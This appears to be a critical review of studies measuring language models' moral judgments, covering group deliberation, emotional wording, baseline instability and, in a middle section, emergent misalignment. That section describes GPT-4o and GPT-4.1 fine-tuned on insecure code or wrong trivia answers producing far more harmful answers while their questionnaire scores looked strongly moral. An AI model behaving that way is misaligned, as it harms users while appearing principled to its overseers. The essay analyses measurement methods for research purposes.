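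The regression also assumes that discussion has the same effect on every dilemma. If the effect varied across the 32 personal dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would rise from 0.05 to about 0.18. The estimate would still be about 3.2 standard errors from zero, so the result holds under either correction.

The main weakness is that the solo and group conditions differed in several ways. A solo model wrote one argument, whereas every group went through six rounds before the final ratings. The group prompt also asked for a consensus and invited agents to adjust their opinions. The rise could therefore come from longer deliberation, the request for consensus or seeing earlier ratings. Having a solo model deliberate for six rounds would test the first explanation, and having groups exchange arguments without ratings would test the third.

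The results still support a fairly narrow claim, that in this format models rate direct harm for the greater good as more acceptable after six rounds of discussion, although the effect in GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. A uniform change in how the models use the scale does not explain this well. The title's broader claim is doubtful because, in a separate set of dilemmas, Qwen3 and QwQ became more accepting of harmful actions after discussion, but Qwen2.5 became less accepting of them, and GPT-4.1 became much less accepting of harmful omissions.

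### When training on harmful data changes the answers

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and some have given moral questionnaires to the resulting models.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) compared three versions of each of four models: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code and a control fine-tuned on secure code. Each version answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In the original GPT-4o, 19% of the ratings were at either end of the scale, compared with 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after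 fine-tuning on secure code.

On the moral questionnaire, harmful training raised the share of ratings at the ends of the scale by 54 percentage points. Harmless training raised it by 29, so more than half of the rise may have come from fine-tuning itself. On a personality questionnaire, the share was 29.8% for the original GPT-4o, 60.4% after harmful training and 27.1% after harmless training. Harmful training therefore increased the use of the ends on both questionnaires, but harmless training did so only on the moral one.

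The personality questionnaire is a non-moral control, so this result is evidence against interpreting the change as a change in moral judgment. Costa and Vicente interpret it differently. They use the questionnaires to study how well a model plays different characters, and they propose that harmful training damages this ability.

Most of GPT-4o's extreme ratings after harmful training must have been fairly repeatable, because its ten answers to an item differed by four points or more for only 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and item. If more variation between runs had produced most of the ratings at both ends of the scale, such large differences would have been far more common. The repeatability points to bunched thresholds or to characters with more extreme views. However, the temperature was only 0.1, so a model that gave the two ends almost equal probability would still have repeated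 the slightly more likely answer. The token probabilities would show whether this happened.

Difficulty producing the middle digits is not the explanation either. In another test, GPT-4o had to look up a letter in a shuffled table and return the matching number from 0 to 5. All three versions did this correctly 300 times out of 300. The test doesn't rule out a preference for extreme digits when a question has no correct answer.

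The most misleading ratings came from the models answering as themselves. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave high ratings on almost every moral foundation, including care and fairness. But their alignment scores on open-ended questions, which a model judge gave on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 93 to 42 for GPT-4.1 and from 93 to 68 for GPT-4o. If we took the ratings at face value, we would conclude that both models had strong moral concerns, even though their behaviour had become much worse.

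Costa and Vicente interpret the uniformly high scores as a loss of distinctions within the model's default character. They found that toxic characters played by the original models scored low on care and fairness, so the fine-tuned models had not simply adopted such a character. But every item on this questionnaire is forward-keyed, so a tendency to agree or to choose high numbers would also produce uniformly high scores. The personality questionnaire has reverse-keyed items, and Costa and Vicente already have GPT-4o's answers to it. Averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately would show whether the fine-tuned version tended to agree when it played characters.

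Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave the newer MFQ-2 to fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. This questionnaire divides fairness into equality and proportionality, meaning rewards in line with contribution. One version had trained on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on insecure code. The scores run from −0.5, the pole that the original models mostly favour when they describe their own morality, to 0.5, the opposite pole:

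| Foundation | Original GPT-4.1 | After wrong trivia answers | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| Authority | −0.31 | 0.24 | −0.41 |
| Loyalty | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Proportionality | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.42 |
| Equality | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Purity | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.29 |

After training on insecure code, all six of the model's scores were clearly negative. This appears to mean that it agreed with most statements, much like the GPT-4.1 that Costa and Vicente trained on the same kind of data. After training on the wrong trivia answers, all six scores had the opposite sign from the original model's. A tendency to answer towards one side of the scale can't produce this, because four scores moved one way and two moved the other.

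The reversal still might not come from new values. A model trained on wrong answers may have learned to give the opposite of its usual answer to any question.

A second test supports this explanation. Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to place themselves between two poles, such as equality and inequality. The original GPT-4.1 scored −0.47 on equality in this test but 0.23 on the questionnaire. After training on wrong answers, it scored 0.26 and −0.33, so both scores changed sign. Purity followed the same pattern. A habit of giving the opposite answer would reverse both scores, whereas a new hostility to equality should have moved them in the same direction.

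Researchers could test for such a habit by asking the model to rate statements unrelated to morality, such as "Paris is the capital of France". If the model strongly disagreed, the habit alone could explain its moral ratings.

The second test also helps to interpret the answers of the model trained on insecure code. It used four formats: choosing one of two words, answering in a language that stood for one of the poles, rating a statement, and giving a number. In the first three, the researchers swapped the order of the poles, the languages assigned to them, or the direction of the statement, so that most preferences for one side would cancel out. The model's strong agreement on the questionnaire disappeared in this test, where its average over the six foundations was 0.04, compared with −0.41 on the questionnaire. An average near zero could mean a cancelled bias or inconsistent answers,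 but neither would be evidence of firm moral commitments.

The training did change how these models behave. Vaugrante and colleagues gave each model 320 provocative prompts and had a language model rate its most harmful answer to each from 1 to 5. The average for the largest GPT-4.1 rose from 1.29 to 4.20 after training on wrong trivia answers and to 2.66 after training on insecure code. The claim that training on narrow, harmful data can make a model behave badly more generally therefore still holds, because it rests on what the models wrote and not on their questionnaire ratings. Those ratings show that the training changed how the models answer rating scales, but they are a poor guide to which values changed. Taken alone, the ratings after training on insecure code would have suggested a change in the wrong direction.

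### When a prompt mentions an emotion

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used 4,678 everyday situations on which people tend to disagree, taken from a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two new versions of each situation, one with a positive emotion added and one with a negative emotion. For example, a person "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" felt relief in one version and sadness in the other. Seven models rated the acceptability of the original and both new versions from 1 to 7.

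Qwen3 8B's ratings changed the most, rising by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and falling by 1.15 with a negative one. The changes were much smaller for GPT-5.1 (+0.12 and −0.24) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.12 and −0.17).

The paper describes the ratings as independent, but a single prompt contained all three versions and an instruction to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added". For each emotional version, the model also had to write a sentence comparing it with the original. These instructions suggested that the researchers expected the ratings to differ.

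An advantage of showing all three versions in one prompt is that the model probably uses the same thresholds for each. A general lean towards high numbers could not raise one rating and lower another. But this design doesn't measure how the model would rate an emotional version on its own, which is how a user would normally present a situation. To find out, researchers would need to show each version in a separate conversation and remove the sentence about change.

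The emotions may also have changed the act. One of the four templates begins with "Out of" and the emotion, which gives the person's motive. Someone who reports a colleague out of compassion for a customer has arguably acted differently from someone who does it out of anger. "Feeling remorse" implies that the person regrets what they are doing. A changed rating may then be a sensible judgment of a different situation.

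The results for single emotions fit this reading. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it raised acceptability ratings in most models and for all four human annotators. Relief, a positive emotion, often lowered the models' ratings. If the models had responded only to whether a word was pleasant, remorse would have lowered the ratings and relief would have raised them.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people's ratings don't shift systematically as the models' do, but they tested only four annotators, who rated 100 situations. The annotators' average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. Because there were only four annotators, the 95% interval for negative emotions is wide, from about −0.5 to +1.0, and includes the average shifts of five of the seven models. For positive emotions, the interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.6, and four models shifted by more than that.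 The comparison suggests that some models, mostly small ones, overreact to positive emotions, but it provides no evidence that GPT-5.1 reacts differently from people.

The study reports that emotions reversed moral judgments in up to 20% of cases. Each case is a set of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable, such as expecting dinner from a boyfriend because it is an anniversary or because his brother has died. The study counts a set as reversed if the difference between the average ratings of the reasonable and unreasonable claims changes sign. By the published formula, this includes sets where the averages become equal and sets where the model first had the order wrong and then got it right. The 20% was the highest figure for any model, and the figure for GPT-5.1 was 3% to 4%.

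Saim and Jiang also report that the difference between reasonable and unreasonable claims shrank in 18% to 58% of sets. If the emotions had only added random variation to ratings that already varied in the same way, the difference would have shrunk in about half of the sets. Most of the reported figures are lower than that.

Several models, especially small ones, change their ratings considerably when a prompt puts emotional and neutral versions side by side and asks about the difference. Whether emotional wording biases their judgment in ordinary use is still unknown.

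### Baselines, separate conversations and choices

Each of these studies would be easier to interpret if we knew how much ratings change when nothing relevant does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures this for verdicts. Four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum that Saim and Jiang used. When the researchers repeated a dilemma unchanged, the verdict changed in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

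For emotional wording, the baseline would be an equally short addition with no emotional content, such as "On a Tuesday". Researchers could subtract the effect of that addition from the effect of "Feeling joy". Each version would need to be rated in a separate conversation so that it couldn't influence the rating of another.

For group discussion, the more relevant baseline is how much judgments change when researchers ask for them differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared structured prompts that differed in, for example, whether the explanation or the verdict came first, and the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Keshmirian and colleagues' solo and group prompts differ much more, so the prompts, rather than the discussion, may explain part of the difference between their conditions.

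Trying several scales would help in all three cases, but stable answers across formats aren't enough to show a change in moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, training that made a model's verdicts depend less on the order of the options also lowered its accuracy in matching fables to their morals, from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its verdicts sided with the narrator about as often as before, and the share of indirect, hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. On a rating scale, less hedging could push a model's answers towards the ends without any change in its moral judgment.

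Choices provide evidence that does not depend on how a model uses words such as "acceptable", but a single choice can miss a real change. In Keshmirian and colleagues' study, solo ratings of personal dilemmas were on average below neutral, so a model could come to disapprove less of pushing someone to their death and still refuse to do it. Researchers could detect smaller changes by asking whether to sacrifice one person to save two, five, fifty or a thousand, and recording the number at which the model agrees to the sacrifice. They would have to vary the order and wording of the options. If that number fell from fifty to five after a discussion, but stayed at fifty when the model deliberated alone for just as long, a looser use of the rating scale could not explain the difference.
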